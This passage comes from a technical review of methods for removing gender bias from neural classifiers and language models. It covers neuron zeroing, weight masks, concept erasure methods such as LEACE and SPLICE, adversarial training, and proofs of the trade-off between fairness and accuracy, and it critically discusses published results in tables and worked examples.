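| Training of the gates | Accuracy | Share of network removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 88.9% | 0% |
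| Plain task error | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Plain task error and information term | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Reweighted task error | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Reweighted task error and information term | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Reweighting accounts for most of the gain. The information term, the part of the loss aimed directly at the representation, made the network smaller but barely affected its accuracy. It also didn't hide the bias. A new attacker predicted the background colour with 97.6% accuracy before BISE and 82.1% afterwards, compared with 10% for guessing. BISE mostly makes the network rely less on the colour, while much of the colour information remains in the representation.

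These experiments include the control that the 2019 and 2025 studies of Confounder Filtering lack. Accuracy fell rapidly when the researchers removed randomly chosen parts of the network, and it never rose above the original network's when they removed the parts with the smallest weights. Only the trained gates improved on the original network's accuracy, so on this task it matters which neurons a mask removes.

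The gender experiment used photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people were women. BISE raised accuracy from 76.5% to 89.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 91.8%. BISE also worked without gender labels. The researchers trained a second network for one epoch, on the assumption that a network learns the easy shortcut first, and used its predictions in place of the labels. Accuracy was then 87.5%, though this averages only the three best runs.

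BISE can only find a subnetwork that already exists in the trained network. When 99.9% of the training digits had their usual colour, the original network's accuracy on the unbiased test was 10.0%, no better than guessing, and BISE reached only 15.7%. Fine-tuning the remaining weights raised accuracy to 60.5%.

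## Switching off gender neurons in language models

BISE switches off neurons in networks that classify text. Other researchers have tried something similar with language models that generate text, to stop them from assuming, for example, that a nurse is a woman. These models do not predict a diagnosis or occupation, and the gender in question is that of a person in the text, not its author, so the results apply to classifiers only by analogy. Losing the link between "sister" and "she" would harm a text generator but not a dementia classifier. The experiments are still useful here because some of them measure what else a network loses along with its bias.

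### Factual and stereotyped gender

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, call gender factual when it is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister" or "woman", and stereotypical when an occupation or trait only suggests it. In "The sister is nice, isn't ___", the word "sister" determines that the next word is "she", while in "The nurse is nice, isn't ___", only a stereotype favours "she". They also treat first names as factual. They built 91,490 prompts covering both kinds of gender and used 6,992 of them to study two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

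Veloso and Schütze first searched each model for circuits, the smallest sets of internal connections that reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance on one type of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes also reproduced all of the model's performance on predicting gender from pronouns, as in "She identifies as ___". They conclude that the two kinds of gender are severely entangled. This result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the stereotype circuit did better on the pronoun prompts than the circuit they had found for those prompts. It may contain more of the general connections needed for any prompt of this kind.

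### Choosing neurons by integrated gradients

Veloso and Schütze then tested individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much the neuron contributes to the probability P of the expected word:

Attr = (w̄/m) Σₖ ∂P(k w̄/m)/∂w, for k = 1 to m.

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual value for a prompt. The method raises the neuron from zero to w̄ in m = 20 steps, measures at each step how steeply P changes, and multiplies the average slope by w̄. If w̄ is 2 and the average slope is 0.05, the score is 0.1, so the neuron accounts for about 10 percentage points of the word's probability. A neuron that makes the word less likely gets a negative score.

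The researchers chose the neurons with the highest scores on prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped person, such as "The gender of the nurturing person is?" They set the top 10 or top 50 to zero. Llama has about 459,000 of these neurons, so 50 are about 0.01% of them.

### The loss of factual gender knowledge

The table shows how often each model gave the highest probability to the expected gender, the opposite gender or a neutral word ("they" or "person"), before and after zeroing 50 neurons. For stereotyped prompts, the expected gender is the one that fits the stereotype.

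| Model and prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotyped | 78.75% → 52.5% | 21.25% → 17.5% | 0% → 30% |
| Llama, factual | 100% → 89.56% | 0% → 5.49% | 0% → 4.95% |
| Olmo, stereotyped | 77.5% → 66.25% | 16.25% → 22.5% | 6.25% → 11.25% |
| Olmo, factual | 98.9% → 93.41% | 1.1% → 4.95% | 0% → 1.65% |

Stereotyped answers became less common in both models, and in Llama neutral words replaced most of them. But Llama also began to make mistakes about people whose gender the prompt had stated. The percentages are consistent with Llama getting none of 182 factual prompts wrong before the neurons were switched off and 19 wrong afterwards.

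Zeroing only 10 neurons in Olmo looks like a better compromise. It reduced stereotyped answers to 65%, slightly lower than with 50 neurons, while correct factual answers fell only to 97.25%. However, on factual prompts the correct word starts out much more probable than the alternative, so a model can lose much of its confidence before its answer changes. The difference in probability between the masculine and feminine words shows this loss earlier. With 50 neurons zeroed in Llama, this difference shrank by 66% on stereotyped prompts and by 59% on factual ones. In Olmo it shrank by 36% and 42%. The neurons seem to strengthen gendered predictions whether or not the text justifies them.

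Two control experiments on Llama support this interpretation. Zeroing 50 random neurons had almost no effect, so the choice of neurons mattered. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed neurons that had high scores only for stereotyped prompts, an approach similar to the difference mask for dementia and gender weights in BERT. This changed no answers. The neurons that affected stereotypes were the ones that Llama also used for factual gender.

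Zeroing neurons also damaged grammar. Across prompts that mention a stereotyped person and then call for a pronoun, zeroing just five neurons in Olmo cut the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

Some of the damage may come from the value zero itself, which a neuron may rarely take in normal use. Veloso and Schütze also tried setting the 50 neurons to their average values. In Llama, this harmed factual knowledge much less than zeroing did. Correct answers fell only to 98.9%, while stereotyped answers still fell to 68.75%. In Olmo, it did much more harm than zeroing, and correct factual answers dropped to 73.08%. The damage therefore depends on the replacement value as well as on the neurons, and neither value was safer in both models.

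### Why a stereotype benchmark can reward damage

StereoSet, a common benchmark, offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete each sentence. On the 104 sentences that Veloso and Schütze used, zeroing 50 neurons in Olmo reduced the share of stereotyped choices from 68.3% to 62.5% and raised the share of anti-stereotyped ones from 19.2% to 22.1%. This is a modest improvement on this benchmark, but StereoSet doesn't test whether the model still uses "she" for a sister.

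A model with no information about gender would produce "he" and "she" equally often after "nurse", which would count as perfectly unbiased, but it would also do so after "sister", where "she" is the right pronoun.

The benchmark *DiFair* (2023) tests models on sentences with and without gender cues. A good method should shrink the difference between masculine and feminine words only where there are no cues. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama shrank it by 66% both with and without cues.

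### NEAT: balanced stereotypes and wrong pronouns

The results of Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, show the problem more starkly. They studied GPT-2 Large, an older language model with 774 million weights. They averaged its representations of 2,000 biographical sentences about people in stereotypically male professions, fed the average back into the model, and zeroed one neuron at a time. A neuron's "male" score is

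Σ |Δ log p(male words)| − Σ |Δ log p(female words)|,

where Δ log p is the change in a word's log-probability after zeroing. The male words include "he", "father" and "king". They found "female" neurons in the same way, with the roles reversed.

The researchers then measured how often the model correctly predicted the gender of people in Bias in Bios. They also tested it on IndiBias, which contains 561 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences about India. An unbiased model should favour each kind half the time.

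| Neurons zeroed | Correct for men | Correct for women | Stereotyped sentence favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% | 61.3% |
| 1 male | 69.2% | 98.6% | 55.4% |
| 11 male | 5.0% | 99.2% | 50.3% |
| 1 female | 97.6% | 13.9% | 57.0% |
| 11 female | 96.5% | 2.9% | 50.1% |

Zeroing 11 male neurons makes the stereotype score almost perfect, but the model then gets the gender of 95% of the men wrong. Kavuri and colleagues present the stereotype score as evidence that they neutralised the bias. The errors are not surprising, since the researchers selected neurons by scoring each one's effect on words that state gender, such as "he" and "father".

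The exact accuracies are uncertain. The paper reports a test set of 400 biographies, but some of its accuracies for women differ by only 0.02 percentage points, which would require thousands of biographies. The collapse is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

Kavuri and colleagues also zeroed groups of neurons, with settings from "Cluster of 2" to "Cluster of 100". In the method section, they describe sorting all neurons into k clusters and zeroing the most relevant cluster, so the numbers in these names should be values of k. In the appendix, however, they describe the setting of 33 as deactivating 33 neurons.

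The results fit the appendix better. If the setting were the number of clusters, a higher setting would usually mean fewer neurons in each cluster and so less damage, but average accuracy fell from 70.1% at a setting of 2 to 13.3% at 100. Another row, for 20 other clusters of 2, makes sense as 40 neurons, because its average accuracy of 28.4% lies between the 41.6% at 33 and the 27.6% at 50.

At 33, the model was right for 42.7% of the men and 40.5% of the women. The 2.2-point gap is smaller than the original model's 3.3, but only because the model had become about equally bad for both. These accuracies are also oddly low. The paper's scoring rule always makes the model choose one of two genders, so random guessing would average 50%. Perhaps the actual scoring counted answers without a gendered word as wrong.

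### Fairness Pruning: do the neurons regulate bias?

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for neurons that respond to a change in a person's description. They gave three models with one to three billion weights pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street". A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average values for the two prompts, averaged over all pairs. They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons.

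Most of the experiments concern religion, age and race. The table shows bias scores for religion on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Positive scores mean answers lean towards the stereotype.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Questions without enough information | Questions with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
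| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Zeroing more neurons did not steadily reduce bias, and sometimes increased it. Martra and colleagues conclude that the neurons regulate the expression of bias rather than store it. They argue that removing stored bias should lower both scores. They also point out that zeroing only the neuron most responsive to religion barely changed the results.

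Neither observation rules out that the model stores gender associations in its neurons. The score ignores signs, as Confounder Filtering's does, so it selects both neurons that strengthen a stereotype and neurons that weaken it. If a model stored opposing associations in different neurons, removing a mixture of them would also raise or lower the model's scores unpredictably. If it stored the same association in many neurons, removing one would hardly change it. Martra and colleagues acknowledge the problem with signs and propose a signed score for future work.

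The researchers tested gender less than the other biases they studied. They zeroed 5 and 20 gender neurons only in Salamandra-2B, a model with a lot of Spanish in its training data, and reported sample texts but no gender bias score. In one sample, a girl says she wants to be a pilot. In the original model's continuation, the adults pity her. With five neurons zeroed, the adults think it is a great idea but can't imagine her flying. Zeroing gender neurons also changed the model's religious bias scores.

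In the abstract, Martra and colleagues report that zeroing "at most 40 neurons" preserved 99.49% of general abilities. That average comes from four runs on Llama-3.2-1B with 5 or 20 neurons, none of them for gender. They infer that bias and general abilities depend on separable circuits. But 20 neurons are about 0.015% of the model's total, and without a comparison with random neurons, the result may only show that losing so few rarely matters. The five ability tests covered text prediction, general knowledge, science questions and common sense in two languages, so they could easily miss a loss of factual gender knowledge.

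### GRADIEND: rewriting weights without zeroing them

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, adjusts weights instead of switching off neurons. Like ModDiffy, it can change a weight by any amount, but it learns the direction of each change from gradients and uses no adversary.

Training uses sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". The method computes two gradients of the model's weights, g₊ for the correct pronoun ("she") and g₋ for the other one ("he"). Subtracting them cancels most of what the two have in common, such as the changes that would make any pronoun more likely. A small network then learns to predict the difference from g₊ alone, by way of a single number h:

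h = tanh(a·g₊ + b)

g₊ − g₋ ≈ h d + e

The lists a, d and e each have one entry per weight the method can change, and b is a single number. Because everything has to pass through h, training makes h a gender feature. Its value is near +1 for female examples, near −1 for male ones, and mostly near 0 for words unrelated to gender.

To change the model, the researchers choose a value of h and a step size α, and replace the weights W with

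W + α(h d + e).

If a weight is 0.400, its entry in h d + e is 0.3 and α is 0.01, the new weight is 0.403. The method can change every weight except those in the final prediction layer. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and α for each model and chose the one with the highest product of three scores. The scores are higher when the model predicts general language well, when "he" and "she" have similar probabilities, and when their combined probability is high. The last score rules out models that achieve balance by making both pronouns unlikely.

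The seven models tested include four BERT-type encoders, which people often turn into classifiers. The bias rank below combines two bias tests across the models, and higher is better. The other columns show average scores for recognising sensible sentences (from StereoSet) and for two sets of language tasks.

| Version | Bias rank | Sensible sentences | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.17 | 87.46 | 68.70 | 52.37 |
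| GRADIEND | 0.46 | 86.72 | 68.70 | 51.73 |
| INLP | 0.67 | 87.56 | 68.83 | 51.55 |
| GRADIEND and INLP | 0.88 | 87.06 | 68.23 | 50.65 |
| GRADIEND, made female-biased | 0.36 | 86.71 | 68.61 | 52.78 |
| GRADIEND, made male-biased | 0.32 | 87.13 | 69.64 | 52.02 |

GRADIEND alone lowered each measure of language ability by less than one point. Combining it with INLP gave the best bias rank and lowered the SuperGLUE score by 1.7 points. The rank only orders the methods and doesn't measure how much bias each one removed.

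The last two rows cast doubt on the bias tests. Drechsel and Herbold deliberately made these versions favour one gender, yet both ranked as less biased than the original models. A method can apparently do well on these tests by disturbing the model's usual associations, even if it replaces them with a different bias.

The main results also include no test of factual gender knowledge, which this method may damage. The training sentences link "Alice" to "she", which is a factual association under GKnow's definition, and the debiasing update weakens these links. A model could keep its GLUE score and still become less certain which pronoun to use for Alice.

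Someone building a classifier would care less about losing that link than about whether the change lasts through fine-tuning. GLUE normally involves fine-tuning a model on each task, but the bias scores were measured before fine-tuning. Training on data where gender predicts the label could teach the rewritten model to use gender again.

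## How masking weights differs from changing representations

The methods described so far intervene at different points in a classifier, and they also differ in what they optimise and what they guarantee.

| Method | What it changes | What it optimises | Use of gender labels | How to undo it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder Filtering | Head weights, set to zero | Nothing; it ranks weights by how much they change | To find the mask | Restore the saved weights | None |
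| Extended Confounding Filter, Dual Filter | Weights throughout the network, set to zero | Nothing; same kind of ranking | To find the mask | Restore the saved weights | None |
| ModDiffy, ConGater | Small weight changes or added gates | Task accuracy and hidden gender | To train the additions | Switch them off | None |
| Adversarial training | All encoder weights | Task accuracy and the adversary's failure | Throughout training | Go back to an earlier copy | None in practice |
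| LEACE | The representation | The smallest change that makes the group averages equal | To fit the formula | Skip the step | No linear attacker gains, on the fitting data |
| Obliviator, conditional autoencoder | The representation | Low dependence on gender, much information kept | To train the transformation | Skip the step | None for an actual training run |

Once in place, none of these methods requires a new person's gender. Anyone who has the original weights can easily undo a mask. An erased representation is safer to share because a recipient who has only the edited vectors can't restore the removed direction, although someone who also has the encoder and the texts can recompute the original vectors.

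LEACE's guarantee weakens on new data. He et al. tested this on celebrity photographs using AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, linear attackers scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. Nonlinear attackers scored 0.86 to 0.90.

They also show that the squared error left on new data grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. For BERT representations of the 257,000 training biographies that Shen and colleagues used, this ratio is about 0.003. For the 480 training transcripts in the dementia experiments it would be 1.6, so LEACE's guarantee would probably be of little use there.

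### Masking the head leaves the representation as it was

An attacker tries to predict gender from the vectors h(x) that the encoder produces. Confounder Filtering changes only the head, so these vectors and the attacker's success stay the same. They would stay the same even if the mask removed the whole head, so we can't use leakage to judge whether the method has worked.

A mask on the head also affects only that head. If a hospital reuses the encoder for another task, the new head still receives all the gender information in the encoder's output.

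A small example shows why a mask may fail even for its own head. Let t be the diagnosis, +1 for dementia and −1 for none, and let g be gender, +1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose the encoder represents each transcript by two numbers, (t + g, t − g), and the head has the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The score is

0.8(t + g) + 0.2(t − g) = t + 0.6g.

A positive score means dementia.

| Person | Representation | Original score | First weight zeroed | Second weight zeroed | Direction (1, −1) removed |
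|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with dementia | (2, 0) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Man with dementia | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy woman | (0, −2) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Healthy man | (−2, 0) | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | −1 |

The original classifier labels everyone correctly, though its scores depend partly on gender. Zeroing the first weight leaves 0.2t − 0.2g, and zeroing the second leaves 0.8t + 0.8g. Either way, gender now affects the score as much as the diagnosis does, whereas before it had 0.6 times the effect. Half the people now score zero, so the classifier can't classify them.

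Projection works better here. The representation's component along (1, −1) is g(1, −1), and subtracting it leaves (t, t). The old head then outputs 0.8t + 0.2t = t, which doesn't depend on gender.

The mask fails because it can only switch off whole coordinates, and this encoder spreads gender over both. If the representation had been (t, g), zeroing the second weight would have worked as well as projection. Even with this encoder, setting both head weights to 0.5 would give a score of t, so the mask fails because it can only zero weights, not adjust them. But no change to the head removes gender from the representation.

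### When gender predicts the diagnosis

Now suppose that 75% of the women and 25% of the men have dementia. The average of t is 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, so the average representations are (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5). They differ along the direction (3, −1), which is a mixture:

(3, −1) = (1, 1) + 2(1, −1).

The first part is the direction of the diagnosis and the second is the direction of gender. To make the averages equal, a linear eraser has to remove the mixture. What remains is the component at right angles to it, along (1, 3), which is proportional to

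(t + g) + 3(t − g) = 4t − 2g.

| | With dementia | Healthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | −6 | 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0 |
| Men | 6 | −2 | 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0 |

Both averages are zero, so the representation is linearly guarded, and logistic regression can only give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. But the four values are all different, so an attacker who knows them can identify everyone's gender. Even the rule "positive means woman" is right 75% of the time, because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy.

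The erasure has also moved the representations of some groups closer together. Women with dementia and healthy men are now only 4 apart, while men with dementia and healthy women are 12 apart. Real representations are noisy, so a linear head will make most of its mistakes between the first two groups, which are also the most common groups.

He and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear head's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of this loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. A nonlinear head's AUROC fell by only 0.021.

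They propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. In the dementia example, women and men with the same diagnosis differ along (1, −1), so the variant would remove that direction and leave t. The averages of t still differ between women and men, but only because their rates of diagnosis differ. Fitting TC-LEACE requires gender and diagnosis labels for the same examples.

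On the X-rays, TC-LEACE kept the linear head's score at 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers detected the tube about as well as they did after LEACE (0.767 versus 0.771). On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly related, TC-LEACE's overall advantage on the task was not statistically significant.

Linear guarding also depends on the population. Swapping the dementia rates in the example changes the averages of 4t − 2g to −4 for women and +4 for men, and a linear attacker trained on the new patients can identify gender 87.5% of the time. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves the related general result that no representation can ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity in every population.

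### The cost of equal prediction rates

If dementia is more common among women but a classifier flags the same share of women and men, the classifier must make mistakes, whatever method produced it. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on its errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

Let b be the share of a group that is ill and r the share that the classifier flags. Let FP be the share of the group that is healthy but flagged, and FN the share that is ill but missed. Then r = b + FP − FN, so

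|r − b| = |FP − FN| ≤ FP + FN,

and FP + FN is the group's error rate. If r is the same for women and men, adding the two groups gives

error(women) + error(men) ≥ |r − b(women)| + |r − b(men)| ≥ |b(women) − b(men)|.

If 75% of women and 25% of men are ill, a classifier that flags the same share of each group has error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 50%. If the groups are equally large, its accuracy therefore can't exceed 75%. It can reach this limit by flagging half of each group. For every 100 women and 100 men, it then misses 25 ill women and wrongly flags 25 healthy men. It can also reach the limit by flagging 75% of each group, but then all the errors fall on the men, half of whom get the wrong diagnosis.

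When the base rates are equal, the bound is zero, so equal prediction rates do not necessarily reduce accuracy. The bound is also lower when prediction rates are only partly equalised, because the error rates must then sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. In the dementia example, a parity gap of 0.2 allows accuracy of up to 85%.

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training by predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year from US census records. In those records, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned that much, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

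| Adversary's strength | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

At a strength of 5, the adversary removed most of the parity gap and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. Increasing the strength to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the gap further. The theorem doesn't show that either increase in error was necessary, because the classifier without an adversary already made more errors than the bound requires. The bound matters most when a classifier would otherwise be very accurate.

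The researchers also prove that similar representations bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On the census data, the difference in error rates barely fell, from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 with the strongest one.

### Familiar and shifted data

Real transcripts don't reveal the diagnosis perfectly, so gender can add useful evidence. For example, the only sign of dementia in a transcript might be correct 70% of the time for both women and men, while 75% of the women and 25% of the men in the training data have dementia. For a woman without the sign, the odds of dementia are then 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, so the best guess is still that she has it. The most accurate classifier on these data uses only gender.

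| Dementia rates in the test data (women, men) | Accuracy going by gender | Accuracy going by the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 25% | 75% | 70% |
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 25%, 75% | 25% | 70% |

Removing gender lowers accuracy by five points on data like the training data and raises it by 45 points when the rates are reversed. The two classifiers are equally accurate at rates of 70% and 30%, so even a moderate shift in the rates makes removal worthwhile in this example.

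In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that removing group information can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data follow the same distribution. They call removal effective if it takes out information about the group that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps everything that helps to predict the label in the test data. Ideal training encodes gender only if gender helps to predict the label, and it then helps just as much on the test data, so removing it loses useful information. Real networks may also encode useless information, so the proof describes an ideal case.

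Jones and colleagues then compared adversarial training with ordinary training on five collections of medical images. When the training and test data matched, adversarial training was never clearly better. They also added three kinds of bias to the training data and tested on unaltered images. Adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how the illness looked in that group, provided a network could easily tell the groups apart. It helped little when the bias affected how common the illness was or how doctors labelled it.

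The failure with unequal illness rates is relevant to the dementia example, which has the same kind of confounding. A method can bring a gain when the rates shift, but it still has to separate gender from the signs of illness. When the illness is more common in one group, an ordinary adversary penalises information about both gender and illness, much as linear erasure removes the mixed direction (3, −1).

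This also limits what the 2025 dementia results show about how much masking hurts performance. Sheng and colleagues tested most of their masks on data where the link between gender and dementia was reversed, so relying on gender causes errors. A mask that barely lowers AUPRC there could lower it more in a clinic whose patients resemble the training data.

### Removal that damages the task

In the example above, the direction that best separates women from men includes some information about the diagnosis, because the diagnosis helps to predict gender. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can happen even when a classifier doesn't need the diagnosis to predict gender.

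They assume a representation in which some numbers depend only on gender and others only on the task, and in which the gender numbers alone predict gender perfectly. Their gender classifier maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the task numbers happen to separate these nearest examples by gender, the classifier can widen its margin by giving the task numbers some weight, so it learns to use them even though they don't improve its accuracy.

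INLP repeatedly trains a linear gender classifier and removes the direction it uses. In this case, the first direction removed mixes gender with the task, and later rounds can't undo this. With enough rounds, INLP can remove the entire representation, which would take only two rounds in the two-number dementia example. In practice, INLP can remove many dimensions without finishing. In a part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

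Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument against adversarial training. They prove that an encoder that still uses gender can give the task classifier a wider margin than one that doesn't, while leaving the adversary's accuracy the same. Under some further assumptions, the encoder that uses gender does better on the training objective.

They first trained classifiers that should need no correction, using data with only one value of the unwanted attribute, such as only tweets by women, so that the classifiers could not learn to use the attribute as a shortcut. They then applied INLP and repeated this with different values of κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute go together, where 0.5 means no link.

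| Task | Attribute to remove | Task accuracy after INLP when κ was above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | About 50%, no better than guessing |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% |

Stopping INLP early avoids the collapse but can make the classifier's predictions depend more on the unwanted attribute. In a synthetic task with κ = 0.8, accuracy had just begun to fall after seven rounds of INLP. At that point, changing the unwanted attribute in a sentence changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

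The collapse partly reflects the set-up. In these experiments Kumar and colleagues kept the head frozen, whereas INLP's developers retrain it after the projection. An accuracy of 50% with a frozen head shows that the directions this head relied on are gone, but a new head might find others. (Kumar and colleagues also ran a version with retraining.)

To test adversarial training, they looked at the examples that go against the usual pattern. Their spuriousness score is

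|1 − accuracy / accuracy of a clean classifier|,

with both accuracies measured on these examples. If a clean classifier gets 80% of them right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score for negation words, though it stayed well above zero. For gender and race in tweets, it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a clean classifier, its score rose.

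They recommend checking whether a removal method makes a clean classifier start using the attribute. To test a weight mask this way, one could train a dementia classifier on women only, apply a gender mask, and see whether its scores for men and women with the same diagnosis begin to diverge. They also suggest placing fairness constraints on the predictions themselves, which are easier to define and check than the contents of a representation.

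### Later attempts to protect the task

LEACE avoids part of the problem because it needs no trained gender classifier and removes only one direction for two genders. That direction still contains some task information when gender and the task label are related. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore introduces SPLICE, which also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. He and colleagues call this variant SPLINCE.

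The condition has limited benefit. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE, LEACE and SAL all lead to the same predictions if a linear head is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The methods remove the same direction and differ only in how they transform what remains, which the new head can compensate for. In the two-number example, each leaves a multiple of 4t − 2g.

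SPLICE can help when the head is regularised or stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT to tell professors from people in other occupations, strengthened the link between gender and occupation in steps, and tested on biographies without such a link. With a regularised head, SPLICE was more accurate than LEACE and SAL when the link was strong, both overall and for the combination of gender and occupation with the lowest accuracy.

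They tested the frozen case on language models, using prompts about occupations. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" increase in Llama 3 8B when a word's stereotyped or factual maleness score rises by one.

| Score that rises | Original model | With SPLICE | With LEACE | With SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype ("plumber") | 3.98 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Fact ("waiter") | 19.02 | 13.43 | 7.68 | 3.50 |

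All three methods removed the stereotype, and SPLICE kept the most factual knowledge. This is a better result than in the experiments that zeroed gender neurons, where factual knowledge usually fell along with the stereotypes. To limit the damage, *MANCE* (2026) instead restricts each change so that the edited representations still resemble ones the model would naturally produce. It can be added to any earlier erasure method.

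Some corrections can make the unwanted information easier to detect. In the chest X-ray study, He and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between images with and without a tube, a method developed for medical images. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC for detecting the tube by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the unedited representations. Part of the average difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction removes too much and leaves a new difference in the opposite direction among these patients.

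### Whether fair representations give fair predictions

Much of the work on erasure and adversarial training rests on the hope that hiding gender will also make predictions fairer. Shen and colleagues tested this by comparing eight ways of training a classifier on the same data. INLP and diverse adversaries are designed to hide the protected attribute. FairBatch and EOGLB adjust the weight or frequency of training examples to equalise errors, without regard to the representation. Gate gives the network the attribute directly.

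Their own two methods use contrastive learning to move texts with the same label closer together and mix texts from different groups. One mixes the groups across all texts, and the other only among texts with the same label.

In the tweet data, the attribute is race and the label is sentiment, and the two are strongly linked in training but not in testing. In the biography data, the attribute is gender and the label is occupation. A fairness score of 100 means that true positive rates are equal across groups. The attacker is a neural network.

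| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: attacker | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 61.2 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 73.3% | 85.6 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 88.6 | 97.6% |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 90.4 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| Gate | 76.2% | 90.1 | 100% | 83.7% | 90.4 | 100% |
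| FairBatch | 75.1% | 90.6 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 89.5 | 98.0% |
| EOGLB | 75.2% | 90.1 | 85.7% | 81.7% | 88.4 | 97.2% |
| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8% | 88.1 | 54.2% | 82.1% | 84.3 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, same label | 74.1% | 84.1 | 80.1% | 81.8% | 85.2 | 84.9% |

Gate is among the fairest methods on both datasets even though its representation completely reveals the attribute. The contrastive method that mixes all texts hides gender best on the biographies but has the lowest fairness score there, slightly below ordinary training. These two cases show that low leakage is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal error rates.

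The correlations between fair representations and fair predictions were 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies. These correlations are weaker evidence than the individual cases. Shen and colleagues calculated them from 20,000 simulated points for each of five groups of methods, but the simulation adds no evidence beyond the eight methods in the table. The attackers also always scored at least 76% on the biographies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a method removes nearly all the gender information.

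Later studies agree that the two aims can diverge. In *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence* (2023), increasing the method's adjustable penalty reduced leakage further but lowered accuracy and worsened the balance between accuracy and fairness. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) argues that a model's stereotyped associations are similarly separate from its fairness on a task.

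Akbari and colleagues provide the missing evidence on thorough removal. They follow one method, Obliviator, as it erases race from tweets step by step. The table gives the results for training data in which race and sentiment are unrelated, and for data in which 80% of the tweets follow a pattern linking the two.

| Attacker's accuracy on race | No link: sentiment accuracy | No link: true-positive-rate gap | 80% link: sentiment accuracy | 80% link: true-positive-rate gap |
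|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 0.136 | 72.4% | 0.382 |
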